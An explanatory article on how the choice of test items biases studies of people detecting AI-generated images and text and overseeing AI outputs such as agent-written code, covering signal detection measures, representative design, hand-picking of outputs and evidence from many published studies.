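# How the choice of test items biases studies of human oversight of AI outputs

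## What these studies measure and why the choice of items matters

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people check a system's outputs and approve, correct or reject them. To test how well people do this, researchers collect a set of items (texts, images, answers or pieces of code), show them to participants, record a judgement on each one and calculate the percentage that were right. That percentage depends on who took part, under what conditions, and which items the researchers chose. Choosing different items from the same AI system can turn a high score into a low one.

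In a *detection study*, participants say whether an AI or a human made each item. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports one such study, run online with 1,664 adults. Each participant labelled 20 face portraits "real" or "AI". Ten were photographs and ten came from the image generators ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Participants were right 85.2% of the time.

In an *oversight study*, participants judge whether an AI's output is correct, safe or good. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people who knew Python work with a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on its own. In some tasks the agent delivered code with a defect that automatic checks missed. The participants repaired 28 of 71 such defects. In most tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so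 asking people how well they check is a poor substitute for testing them.

Recognising that a machine produced something and finding the errors in it are different abilities. A manager who reviews an agent's code already knows that a machine wrote it but still has to find the bug, and a reader who recognises the machine's style in an essay may overlook a false date. Detection studies therefore provide only indirect evidence about supervision. Studies of detection and supervision are scored the same way, though, with researchers counting the flags on a set of items, some of which should be flagged and some of which should not.

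### Catch rates, false alarms and sensitivity

An oversight study by Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, supplies numbers for the basic measures. They built an AI judge that scores teaching videos, then asked twelve experts with teaching experience how far they agreed with its scores. Some of the scores were *planted errors*, mistakes that researchers insert on purpose so that they know where they are. Each one lay at least two points away from the judge's original score on a five-point scale. The analysis covered 26 planted errors and 80 sound scores, which makes 312 expert judgements of faulty items and 960 of sound ones. The experts flagged 44% of the faulty scores and 10% of the sound ones, or roughly these counts:

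| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty score | 137 | 175 | 312 |
| Sound score | 96 | 864 | 960 |
| Total | 233 | 1,039 | 1,272 |

The *catch rate* is the share of faulty items that people flag, here 137 of 312, or 44%. In a detection study, it is the share of AI-made items that people call AI-made. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound or human-made items that people wrongly flag, here 96 of 960, or 10%. The *base rate* is the share of all items that are faulty or AI-made, here 312 of 1,272, or about 25%. *Accuracy* is the share of all items that people judge correctly, here 137 catches plus 864 correct acceptances out of 1,272, or 79%.

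Accuracy overstates how well these experts detected faulty scores. Someone who accepted every score without checking it would have been 75% accurate, because three quarters of the scores were sound. If half the scores had been faulty, experts with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate would have been 67% accurate.

A catch rate can mislead as well, since anyone can raise it by flagging more. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of perception research, therefore separates *sensitivity* (d′), how well a person tells the two sorts of item apart, from *response bias* (c), which answer the person leans towards. With z as the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, the formulas are:

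d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of zero means that a person cannot discriminate at all. A negative c means they tend to flag items, and a positive c means they tend to let them pass. For the experts in the table, d′ is about 1.1 and c is about +0.7, so they could spot bad scores to some extent but were clearly inclined to accept. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) reports a similar bias in detection, where participants tended to call content human-made.

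A detector can catch more AI-made images than another and still be worse at telling them from real ones. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 AI models portraits from the earlier human experiment. One model, Claude Opus 4.8, flagged 96% of the AI-made portraits, compared with 85% for the human participants. But it also flagged 68% of the real photographs, compared with 14% for the humans. These rates give a d′, which measures how well a detector separates the two kinds of image, of about 1.3 for the model and about 2.1 for the humans.

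### The catch rate is an average over items

None of these measures corrects for the choice of items. Suppose that faulty outputs come in several kinds, and that people catch the first kind with probability h₁, the second with probability h₂, and so on. If the kinds make up shares w₁, w₂, … of the faulty items in a study, then

reported catch rate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

In use the same kinds turn up in other shares, v₁, v₂, …, and

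catch rate in use = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …

The two results are sure to agree only if the shares agree, or if people catch every kind equally often. (The h's must carry over too, which they may not do if reviewers at work are more hurried than participants in a study.)

If people catch 90% of easy faults and 30% of hard ones, a study in which 80% of the faulty items are easy will report a catch rate of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%. If easy faults make up only 20% of the faults in real use, the same people with the same skill will catch 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42%. With two kinds of fault, the gap equals the difference in the share of easy faults times the difference in catch rates, here 0.6 × 60 = 36 percentage points. Recruiting more participants would make the 78% estimate more precise but would not reduce this gap.

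Detection rates can differ widely between kinds of test items. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports results for two groups, one judging images of everyday scenes and the other images of special scenarios. The first group caught 58.3% of the AI-made images and the second 39.6%, while both accepted about 80% of the real ones. Some of the gap may come from differences between the groups, but a test built only from everyday scenes would probably overestimate how well people detect AI-made images of special scenarios.

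The same reasoning applies to individual items. In the coding experiment, programmers repaired 39% of the agent's silent defects overall, but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The task with the 75% rate was a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Each task had only about a dozen attempts, so the two extremes are rough, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance. If all six tasks had contained defects as visible as the one in the billing program, the overall rate would have been about 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues write that the difference did not emerge in their pilot runs, and that their aggregate findings are specific to the defects they sampled.

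Accuracy varies even more across the detection literature. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found accuracies from 28%, for 20 language instructors judging translations, to 100%, for two poetry critics judging poems. Ramos found the studies too different in design, participants and outcomes to pool, so this range doesn't isolate the effect of the items. But it is wide enough that no single study's figure represents the general human ability to recognise AI content.

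There is also reason to expect errors in real use to be harder to catch than those in a study. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when developers train AI agents on human supervision, the remaining errors will resemble those that humans miss. Training would reduce the errors that people catch 90% of the time and leave those they catch 30% of the time. The paper predicts this mix rather than measuring it, but if the prediction holds, a catch rate from an ordinary collection of mistakes will overstate how well reviewers catch errors in a well-trained system's output.

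### How selection enters

Researchers rarely set the shares w₁, w₂, … deliberately. The shares follow from how the items reached the study, and three routes are common.

*Convenience sampling* means using the outputs that are easiest to get, such as those of one model, one type of prompt or an existing dataset. It can raise or lower the catch rate, and nobody can tell which without knowing about the wider set of outputs.

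*Curation* means generating many outputs and keeping the ones a person judges best or most convincing. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran each prompt through the image generator Midjourney several times and kept the most realistic results. Participants judged 20 pictures each, as in the experiment by Kim and Kim, but were right only 54% of the time and identified 51.8% of the AI-made images. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%. Pavão acknowledges that the images are "not a random sample" and defends the choice by arguing that people who post such pictures also pick their best ones. That defence is reasonable for pictures posted to impress or deceive, but the paper's title covers AI-generated images in general.

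The 31-point difference between the two experiments cannot be attributed to curation alone, because the generators, photographs and participants also differed. Kim and Kim caution that detectability depends strongly on the generator, the pool of images and the decision context.

*Adversarial selection* means choosing items because people, or a model, fail on them. It lowers the measured success rate of the people or model used to choose the items, and usually that of similar judges too. Selection can also raise the measured rate. Dong and colleagues left 8 of their 34 planted errors out of the analysis, because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. This was reasonable, since a disputed error makes a poor test, but it means the 44% in the table is a catch rate for errors that a careful viewer could verify. Including less clear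 errors would presumably have lowered it.

### Brunswik's argument for sampling situations

The psychologist Egon Brunswik raised this problem in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956). He complained of a double standard in which experimenters take care to recruit enough people to generalise to other people, but then test them on a handful of objects, as if objects did not vary.

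Many of Brunswik's examples came from research on whether people can judge intelligence from appearance, which has much the same structure as a detection study. In one experiment, 63 judges assessed 12 children. In another, 323 judges watched films of 15 students. In the most extreme case, which a researcher had taken from a newspaper, a crowd tried to tell which of two people was a railroad president and which was a criminal. Brunswik considered the large numbers of judges partly wasted and wanted a separate margin of error for the objects being judged.

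Brunswik also described a flawed replication of his own work. He and a colleague had asked ten people to rank 189 schematic drawings of faces. A later researcher repeated the study with 247 people but showed them only the ten faces that had ranked as most extreme in expression. Brunswik accepted that this confirmed the original results for a larger group of people, but it left the other 179 faces untested.

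Brunswik's remedy was *representative design*, in which researchers sample situations from a defined population of situations, just as they sample participants from a population of people. He asked experimenters to resist the temptation to interfere and to leave situations "as they come" (reprinted in Wolf, 2005, *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design*). To show that this was possible, he had someone stop a student in 174 situations during her daily routine and ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. In the 93 situations he analysed, her estimates correlated at about .99 with the measured sizes. Because the situations were a sample of her ordinary surroundings, the result applied to those surroundings and not just to a laboratory.

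Brunswik admitted that the study had consumed an "almost inordinate amount of working time". Representative design also gives researchers less control. Dissanayake and colleagues planted their defects so that participants would see comparable outputs and the researchers would know what there was to find. A random sample of an agent's real work would contain faults that nobody had located, and perhaps very few of them. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* nonetheless applies representative design to medical self-triage, the decision whether and how urgently to seek care. It samples test cases from real situations to evaluate laypeople and symptom-checking apps.

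Brunswik used a second term, *ecological validity*, for how well a cue predicts the thing a person is judging, expressed as a correlation. In preliminary results from a set of magazine photographs, for instance, an object's height in the picture correlated at about .6 with its real distance, which made height a fairly valid cue to distance. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes how later writers conflated the term with representative design. The term now mostly refers to how closely a study's items and conditions match those people face when they make the judgement in practice.

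Many of the images that Midjourney first produced for Pavão looked artificial or stylised, and among those raw outputs that look was presumably a good cue that a picture was AI-made. Curation removed many of these pictures, so participants who sensibly relied on the cue had less to go on than they would have had with unselected images.

Holleman and colleagues object that researchers often invoke ecological validity without saying what they mean by it. Representative design, as they describe it, requires researchers to state which conditions they want to generalise to and how the experiment represents those conditions. For a study of AI outputs, researchers have to name a *target population of outputs*, the full set of outputs to which the conclusion is supposed to apply. Until they do, nobody can say whether their items are too easy, too hard or about right.

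## Deciding which AI outputs the study is about

A good description of the target population lets someone outside the study tell whether its result applies to any given AI output. "AI-generated images" is too vague, because it covers everything from a cartoon made on a phone to a fake passport photo. Researchers need to write down the model and its version, the prompts, the subject matter, the length or format of the outputs, the sampling settings and the date the model produced them.

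### Writing the description

Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) recorded nearly all of this for the news articles in *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, a survey run in the United States, Germany and China from June to September 2022. They used Davinci, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Each prompt contained two complete news articles as examples, then the title and summary of a third, and the model wrote the missing text. The articles covered business, national or international news, and the English and German ones had a target length of 90 to 100 words.

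They also reported the sampling settings, which control how the model picks each word. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to 1, and set two penalties that discourage repetition to 2. With a lower temperature and no penalties, the same model would have written more predictable and repetitive articles, and people might have recognised them more or less often.

The other details can matter just as much. A model given two real articles to imitate will probably sound more like a news agency than one told only to write news. A 100-word article has less room for contradictions than a 1,000-word one. Readers also need the date, because companies sometimes update their products without renaming them.

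For their images, Frank and colleagues reused faces from an earlier study, whose researchers had generated them with StyleGAN2 and checked them by hand for obvious flaws. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of model that learns to make images by competing against a second network trained to spot fakes. Participants saw 16 of these faces and 16 similar photographs, and were right less than half the time. Frank and colleagues conclude that state-of-the-art forgeries are almost indistinguishable from real media. But they also note that image research had recently moved from GANs to diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. They tested no images from diffusion models, so their image result applies to hand-checked StyleGAN2 faces.

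Reusing items from an existing dataset is a form of convenience sampling. It saves time and makes studies easier to compare, but the new study inherits the earlier researchers' choice of generator, subject and quality. The word "representative" in the paper's title describes the people, whom a survey company recruited to quotas in each country. The study had 3,002 participants across the three types of media but only 16 artificial faces, an example of the double standard Brunswik criticised, in which researchers sample people more carefully than items.

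### How far the result moves with the generator

In April 2025, Högemann, Betke and Thomas showed 104 German-speaking adults 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors (*What you see is not what you get anymore*, 2025). Half were photographs from free image libraries, and the other half were made by five generators, five pictures each. The generators were the top five in GenAI Arena, a public ranking that admits only openly available models. That rule excluded Imagen 4 and the image generator in GPT-4o, although both scored higher in another ranking. The prompts named a subject and a photographic style, and some ended in a made-up camera file name to encourage a realistic look. The researchers then chose the 25 pictures from the models' output.

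Participants were right 63.7% of the time. The abstract presents this as the share of AI-generated images that people identified, but the detailed results show that it covers the photographs too. For the AI-generated images alone the catch rate was about 68%, and it depended heavily on the generator:

| AI-generated images counted | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Kolors only | 87% |
| All except FLUX.1-dev | 78% |
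| All five generators | 68% |
| FLUX.1-dev only | 29% |

If Högemann and colleagues had used a single generator, they could have reported either that people usually spot AI-generated images or that they usually don't, depending on which they picked. Participants gave little sign of noticing this difference between generators, since their average confidence was only slightly lower on the FLUX.1-dev pictures than on the others.

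Even the 68% depends on the choice to use five pictures from each model, which gives every model a weight of one fifth. Outside the survey, some generators are far more popular than others. If FLUX.1-dev had made half of the pictures people come across, and the other four models the rest, the catch rate would have been about 54%.

The name of a model family is not specific enough either. FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.1-dev come from the same company, yet the odds of a correct answer were about one seventh as high for FLUX.1-dev pictures as for FLUX.1-schnell pictures. That estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about one thirtieth to almost one half. Högemann and colleagues acknowledge that the particular five pictures may have contributed to FLUX.1-dev's low score.

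Generators don't always differ this much. Kim and Kim's portrait experiment used 70 portraits from each of two generators, and participants caught 88.9% of those from Imagen 3 and 80.4% of those from ChatGPT-4o. Because the gap was 8.5 points in this study and 58 in another, there can be no standard correction for having tested a single model. Researchers have to test several models or limit their conclusion to the one they used.

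### Newer generators are not always harder to spot

Many people expect detection to get steadily harder as generators improve, and Das's results support this. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis published by the research group Epoch AI, US adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

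Better generators are the obvious explanation for the 17-point drop, but they may not account for all of it. The older group consists of one company's models, while the newer group is defined by release date, so a change of maker may contribute to the difference. The whole drop could be credited to better technology only if the prompts, the subjects and the way of choosing images also matched.

A 54% catch rate is close to chance, as the title of the analysis describes it, only if people also flag about half of the real photographs. The everyday-scenes group in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* had a catch rate only four points higher, but it flagged so few real images that its d′ was about 1.05, well above chance.

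Some results go against the trend. Kim and Kim made their portraits with two generators that were state of the art at the time, and people still caught most of the portraits. In another large experiment, people did especially badly on images from an older technology.

Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed an online game in which players judged 15 images per round as real or AI-generated. Over eight days in August 2024, about 12,500 players made roughly 287,000 judgements and were right 62% of the time. The researchers had collected 350 copyright-free photographs and generated about 700 images with DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Amazon Titan v1 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. They then added faces made by GANs, a technique about ten years old at the time. Players misjudged the GAN images 55% of the time, according to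 PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), a news report on the study. That was the highest error rate for any generator, compared with 37% for AI-generated images overall.

Roca and colleagues suggest that people had learned to recognise the polished, studio-like look of images from popular generators. The GANs had learned from amateur photographs and reproduced their amateur look, so their images lacked this familiar cue. This explanation is plausible. The subject of the pictures doesn't easily explain the result, because the GAN images all showed faces, and players did better on faces (65%) than on landscapes (59%), according to PetaPixel.

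The selection of images might explain this result. For each generator, Roca and colleagues tried to include some images with clear flaws and some challenging ones, but not in equal proportions. If they happened to include fewer flawed GAN faces, players would have done worse on GANs for that reason alone. The researchers warn that players' errors don't measure how good each generator is. They also don't name the GAN behind this result, their most surprising one, though they give the version of most of the other models.

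Players also caught fewer than half of the inpaintings. To make these, the researchers had software select an object at random in a real photograph and replaced it with an AI-generated one, so most of the picture remained real. Such images belong in a study of manipulated news photographs but not in a study of pictures generated from scratch. If a study groups inpaintings with fully generated pictures as "AI-generated images", its average detection rate depends on how many of each the researchers made.

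How people use a model also matters. Only two images from diffusion models fooled more than three quarters of players. Both came from Amazon Titan v1, which the researchers had given an existing picture to follow as well as a text prompt. Defining the target population as "images from Titan v1" would not specify whether it includes images guided by an existing picture.

### Training people on one set of faces

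A training study faces the same problem twice, because researchers choose one set of items for teaching and another for testing. In June 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an experiment in which a team at the Australian National University trained people to spot AI-generated faces. Yildirim (2026) describes the procedure in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*. First, 45 participants judged whether faces were real or AI-generated. They then completed six training blocks of 96 trials each, in which they learned whether each face was real and rated it on broad qualities such as symmetry. When they returned to the original task, their average accuracy had nearly doubled, and the best participants were almost perfect.

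The researchers had a reason to expect such training to last. *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* (Macdonald, 2026) explains that earlier courses taught people to look for glitches such as a misshapen ear, but a software update or a different prompt can remove these. The Australian team instead used six general impressions. AI-generated faces tend to look more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. The team attributes this to generators producing something close to an average of the faces they learned from. If that holds for every generator, people trained on faces from one should also get better at spotting faces from the others.

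The direct test would be to train people on faces from one generator and test them on faces from another. Neither Yildirim nor Macdonald reports such a test or names the generator behind the faces. In a passage Yildirim quotes, the study describes generators as being trained on "tens of thousands" of faces. This is weak evidence, but it fits StyleGAN2, which was trained on 70,000 faces, better than a general image generator trained on millions of pictures of all kinds. The type of generator matters because text-to-image generators, unlike StyleGAN2, take written descriptions, so a user can ask for a crooked nose or a forgettable expression. Such requests could weaken the cues that participants had learned.

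The size of the gain also depends on which faces are used. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so participants whose accuracy nearly doubled must have started at around 50% or below. Kim and Kim's participants scored 85%, which no training could have doubled. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn to recognise a set of faces that fooled them at first, but it is not yet known whether the same training helps with faces from the next generator.

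Old images can also limit a training study. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* tested analysts before and after a 30-minute course on the typical flaws of AI-generated images. The test pictures came from a collection that other researchers had already used. Reusing them makes the two studies easier to compare, but a gain on those pictures only shows improvement on images from the generators that made them, and analysts at work will see images from newer generators.

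### Why results expire

Both the mix of outputs and people's chance of catching each kind can change after a study ends. A new version of a model may no longer produce the flaw that people relied on, or users may switch to a different model. People may also be getting more careful or better at noticing anomalies. Högemann and colleagues suggest this because their participants did about as well as those in earlier studies, even though the generators had improved.

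These changes can work in opposite directions, so readers can't update an old figure by subtracting a few points for each year. When Roca and colleagues wrote up their results, almost a year after the game, they thought their 62% probably overestimated people's ability by then. That was a reasonable guess for images that look like ordinary photographs, but it may be wrong for a generator whose style has since become familiar.

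Oversight studies also go out of date, and reviewers' catch rates can fall even when the AI improves. Suppose a coding agent makes ten faults per hundred tasks, six easy to spot and four hard. Reviewers who catch 90% of easy faults and 30% of hard ones will catch 6.6 of the ten, or 66%, and miss 3.4. If an update removes five of the easy faults, the same reviewers will catch 2.1 of the five left. Their catch rate falls to 42%, even though they now miss only 2.9 faults. Quoting the old 66% would then overstate their catch rate, but someone who saw only the 42% might think the update had made the software less safe.

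Researchers cannot prevent this, but they can make a study easier to repeat by publishing the prompts and settings. Others can then use them with a new model and test its outputs in the same way. The old figure still applies to the old version, and later results can be compared with it.

### When one model stands for all AI

Titles and abstracts often omit details given in a careful methods section. Pavão's title, for example, leaves out Midjourney. Guarnera, Zangara and colleagues, in *Human Behavior and Emerging Technologies*, found that people scored between 47% and 55%. The title of their study, "A (Mid)Journey Through Reality", refers to one generator, but their laboratory's announcement refers to state-of-the-art AI-generated images in general. A reader who took that to include Kolors, or the portraits from Imagen 3, would expect people to do far worse on those images than they did.

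"AI text" is just as broad, even for a single model. When Epoch AI tested software that detects AI writing, it used separate conditions for text from a basic prompt of a few words and text that imitates a particular author. Studies of human readers need to separate them too, because a student who asks for an essay "in my own style" is trying to remove the cues that a teacher might notice. Frank and colleagues used 100-word news articles from GPT-3, which are not evidence about either kind of essay.

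A broad label is justified if the items cover what it names. To justify the label "AI-generated images", researchers would need a list of the generators in use, an estimate of how many images each one contributes, and a sample that reflects those shares and the usual range of subjects and prompts. A narrower title avoids this considerable work. For example, "People rarely recognise FLUX.1-dev landscapes and interiors" would have been accurate for part of Högemann and colleagues' data.

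### A target population for AI-written code reviews

Oversight studies can often define their target population more precisely than detection studies, because an organisation that uses an AI system usually keeps a record of the system's outputs. For example, a company's AI assistant might write a review of every proposed change to the company's software, which a programmer then accepts or overrules. Researchers want to know how often programmers notice that a review is wrong.

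They first have to decide what counts as one item. If programmers judge single comments, they can reject a false complaint, but they have no chance to notice a bug that the assistant overlooked. The item should therefore be the whole review together with the code, and reviews that found nothing wrong have to be included, because an overlooked bug may be hidden behind a brief approval. The researchers also have to settle which programming languages and sizes of change they care about, and what happens when the company updates the assistant. With invented details, their statement could read:

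> This study is about the code reviews that our assistant wrote between 1 September and 30 November 2026, using version 3.1 of its language model. The population is every review of a proposed change of 10 to 400 lines in our 40 Python projects, including those with no objections. For each change, the assistant received the altered lines, the complete files around them and the standing instructions printed in the appendix. It wrote one review of at most 600 words at a temperature of 0.2, and nobody edited the review or asked for a second version. We exclude changes to documentation and changes that another program wrote. Our results do not apply to other programming languages, other instructions or later versions of the model unless a new test shows that they do.

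## Drawing the outputs: random draws, hand-picking and the best of many

Once researchers have written down the target population, they have to draw items from it. The company in the example above keeps a record of its assistant's code reviews, so researchers can number every review in the population and use a computer to pick 100 at random. Every review then has the same chance of being picked, and the sample differs from the population only by luck.

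Outputs don't need equal chances of being drawn, as long as the researchers know the chances. Suppose 90% of the reviews concern short changes and 10% concern long ones. A simple random draw of 100 will contain about ten reviews of long changes, too few to say much about them. Researchers can instead draw 50 of each kind and weight the results by each kind's share of all reviews. If programmers notice 70% of the wrong reviews of short changes and 40% of the wrong reviews of long ones, and the assistant errs equally often on both, the overall catch rate is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67%. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 55%.

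Detection studies rarely have such a record to draw from. Their population is usually everything a model would produce from certain prompts, and researchers draw from it by running the prompts. This works as a random draw if they decide in advance how many outputs to take from each prompt and keep them all. But researchers may be tempted to run a prompt again when the first picture has a failure such as a hand with six fingers. Some discard only such failures, as the team behind the faces in Frank and colleagues' survey did. Others generate many outputs and keep the most convincing, as Pavão did with Midjourney pictures.

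### How far picking the best lowers the catch rate

Suppose one prompt produces images that people detect at rates spread evenly from 50% to 95%. People will detect an image drawn at random 72.5% of the time on average. If a researcher instead generates n images and keeps the one that people find hardest to detect, then on average

catch rate for the best of n = 50 + 45/(n + 1)

The formula holds because n random points divide the range from 50 to 95 into n + 1 gaps, which are equally wide on average, and the hardest image lies one gap above 50. With 12 images, the average gap is 45/13, or about 3.5 points, so the hardest image's catch rate averages about 53.5%.

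| Images generated per image kept | Average catch rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 12 | 53.5% |
| 50 | 50.9% |

Most of the drop in the catch rate comes with the first few images. Choosing the better of two images already lowers the rate by 7.5 points, while going from 12 images to 50 lowers it by less than three more. A researcher who tried only a few versions may therefore have changed the result considerably.

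Discarding failures has a much smaller effect. If the researcher throws out only the most obvious of the 12 images and keeps the other 11, the average catch rate falls from 72.5% to about 70.8%.

Picking also changes the result more when the generator's outputs are more uneven. In general, the detection rate for the best of n is below the average by half the range times (n − 1)/(n + 1). If people detected every image from the prompt between 70% and 75% of the time, they would detect the best of 12 only about two percentage points less often than a random one.

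The formula assumes that the researcher can tell which image will fool the most people, but researchers choose by eye, before anyone has taken the test. A researcher who finds the hardest of the 12 images half the time, and otherwise picks at random, would get an average catch rate of about 63%.

Selecting which AI-made images to show doesn't change the real photographs, so a lower catch rate usually means lower sensitivity too. If participants wrongly flag 20% of the photographs with both sets of images, sensitivity (d′) falls from about 1.4 with random images to about 0.9 with the best of 12.

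### GPT-2 poems, picked and unpicked

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, directly measured the effect of hand-picking outputs. They gave GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, the first two lines of poems by professional writers such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and it wrote several continuations of each. The two researchers agreed on the best continuation of each poem for one group of participants and drew one at random from the same outputs for the other group.

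Participants then saw ten pairs of poems, each with one by the professional and one by GPT-2, and had to say which was which. They could earn €0.50 for a correct answer. Guessing would give five correct answers on average. The 89 people who saw randomly drawn poems averaged 6.55, and the 96 who saw hand-picked ones averaged 5.37.

The difference is about 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 17. People were 15.5 points above chance with random poems and 3.7 points above it with hand-picked ones, so picking removed about three quarters of their advantage over guessing. (One sentence in the paper's results swaps the two conditions, but the figures and the discussion agree on the direction.)

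This evidence is unusually clean because the model, the opening lines and the professional poems were the same for both groups. But it comes from one old model and one pair of pickers, who also ran the experiment and had predicted the result.

Participants who saw random poems clearly could tell AI-generated from human-written poetry, although the paper's full title says that people "cannot differentiate" them. Even for the hand-picked poems, the evidence that people were guessing is weak, since the data were only about 1.8 times as likely if they were guessing as if they were not. Across both groups, participants averaged 5.94 out of ten, well above chance.

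In an earlier experiment in the same paper, amateurs wrote the human poems and a smaller version of GPT-2 wrote the AI ones. Köbis and Mossink drew the human poems at random from the valid entries but chose the AI poems themselves, from outputs that had some poetic feature such as rhyme or alliteration. Participants were right 50.2% of the time. Without a random condition to compare it with, that figure looks like clear evidence that people can't recognise AI poetry.

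Hand-picking also changed people's preferences, though by less. A separate group of 384 participants chose the poem they liked better from each pair. They preferred the professional's poem in 6.69 of ten pairs when the researchers had drawn GPT-2's poem at random, and in 6.23 when the researchers had hand-picked it.

Köbis and Mossink describe the choice of outputs as a new "researcher degree of freedom", a decision that researchers can make in several defensible ways and that affects the result. They suggest using standard selection procedures and having other participants pick the outputs.

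### News stories picked for a malicious actor

In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) ran three experiments with news stories by GPT-2. They hand-picked the stories for two of the experiments and explain how in their *Appendix* (2020).

Kreps and colleagues had three sizes of GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* report about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They kept the most credible stories from each model, judging them on grammar and spelling, factual errors such as wrong job titles, and whether they stayed on topic. They selected stories this way to imitate a malicious actor with good English and time to spare. About 1,500 people each read one story and rated its credibility.

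Another experiment, about migrants at the American border, used only the largest model. Kreps and colleagues generated 20 outputs, had two people rank them on similar criteria, and used the top-ranked stories. They wanted a best case for someone spreading misinformation.

In the remaining experiment, the researchers chose the stories at random. Each model wrote 300 stories, and a short program removed lines of advertising, invitations to subscribe and unfinished endings. The researchers then drew 200 of each model's stories and showed each one to a different person. This let them compare the whole spread of credibility instead of a few good examples. Ratings for the smallest model's stories differed sharply from those for the two larger models, whose ratings were almost the same.

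According to the paper's abstract, people are "largely incapable" of distinguishing AI text from human text. The comparisons with original news stories come from the experiments with hand-picked items, so this conclusion applies to stories that a person had chosen. Participants also rated the stories' credibility and did not say who or what had written them. A reader can find a story credible and still suspect that a machine wrote it.

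Participants in the unpicked experiment took part at a different time and had to open the story on a separate website, so the difference between the picked and unpicked experiments cannot be treated as the effect of picking. Köbis and Mossink's design avoids this problem because both groups did the same task.

The word "selected" is also a poor guide to the items' quality. The *Appendix* gives examples of errors the researchers filtered out, including a congressman who chairs a nonexistent committee and the claim that "DPRK" stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both errors appear in the stories it presents as the ones participants read. The top-ranked story for one version of the border experiment strays to the Ukrainian president in its last paragraph. Either the filter was looser than the description suggests, or the models produced nothing better. Readers can notice these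 problems only because Kreps and colleagues published their items in full.

### Images regenerated from the same prompts

The largest test of hand-picking used photographs and realistic AI-made pictures of people. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected 149 real photographs and generated over 3,000 images of similar scenes with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe's Firefly. They kept 450 that did not look AI-made at first glance, and made sure the set included various kinds of flaw. Between February and June 2024, 37,568 visitors to a public website gave about 540,000 answers. They correctly identified 76% of the AI-made images and 74% of the photographs.

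Those averages exclude every image that more than 90% of answers had classified correctly, because Kamali and colleagues wanted to study images that were at least somewhat ambiguous. This removed 68 AI-made images and 4 photographs. Including the 68 AI-made images would put the catch rate between 78% and 80%. For their analysis of flaws, the researchers also dropped the AI-made images that people caught more than 80% of the time, which left 218. People caught about 65% of these, but the images were kept because people often missed them.

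In the second phase, the researchers took 39 of the AI-made images and ran the same prompts again, at least 11 times each. They put all 482 new images on the website without hand-picking. Nearly 3,800 people gave about 84,000 answers. In one case, people had recognized the original Stable Diffusion image as AI-made only 37% of the time. They recognized the 12 new versions between 42% and 83% of the time, a range almost as wide as the one calculated above.

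The hand-picked image was harder to detect than the average new version in 35 of the 39 cases, and harder than all the new versions in 18. A randomly chosen original would have been harder to detect than the average new version about half the time, and harder than all of them in only about three cases.

These counts also give a rough estimate of how selective the team was. If an image is the best of m outputs, it will be harder to detect than a fresh output with probability m/(m + 1), and harder than all of n fresh outputs with probability m/(m + n). The originals were harder than 408 of the 482 new images, which fits a best of five or six. They were harder than every new version in 46% of cases, which fits a best of about 11. The team had generated about seven images for every one it kept, although not all seven came from the same prompt. Researchers choosing by eye therefore seem to have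 done nearly as well as perfect picking would.

#### Why the gap runs from 31 points to 4

Kamali and colleagues break down the effect of hand-picking by how difficult the images were. People caught the new versions 31 percentage points more often than the originals when they had caught the original less than half the time, but only 4 points more often when they had caught it more than 80% of the time. Hand-picking seems to have a large effect on the most convincing images and hardly any on the others.

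Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers chose the 39 images. They sampled images in bands according to how often people had recognized them as AI-generated, then compared the bands. Images in the lowest band were unusually convincing, so further images from the same prompts will tend to be less convincing, even if nobody hand-picked the originals. The opposite happens in the highest band, where the originals were unusually poor and further images will tend to be better.

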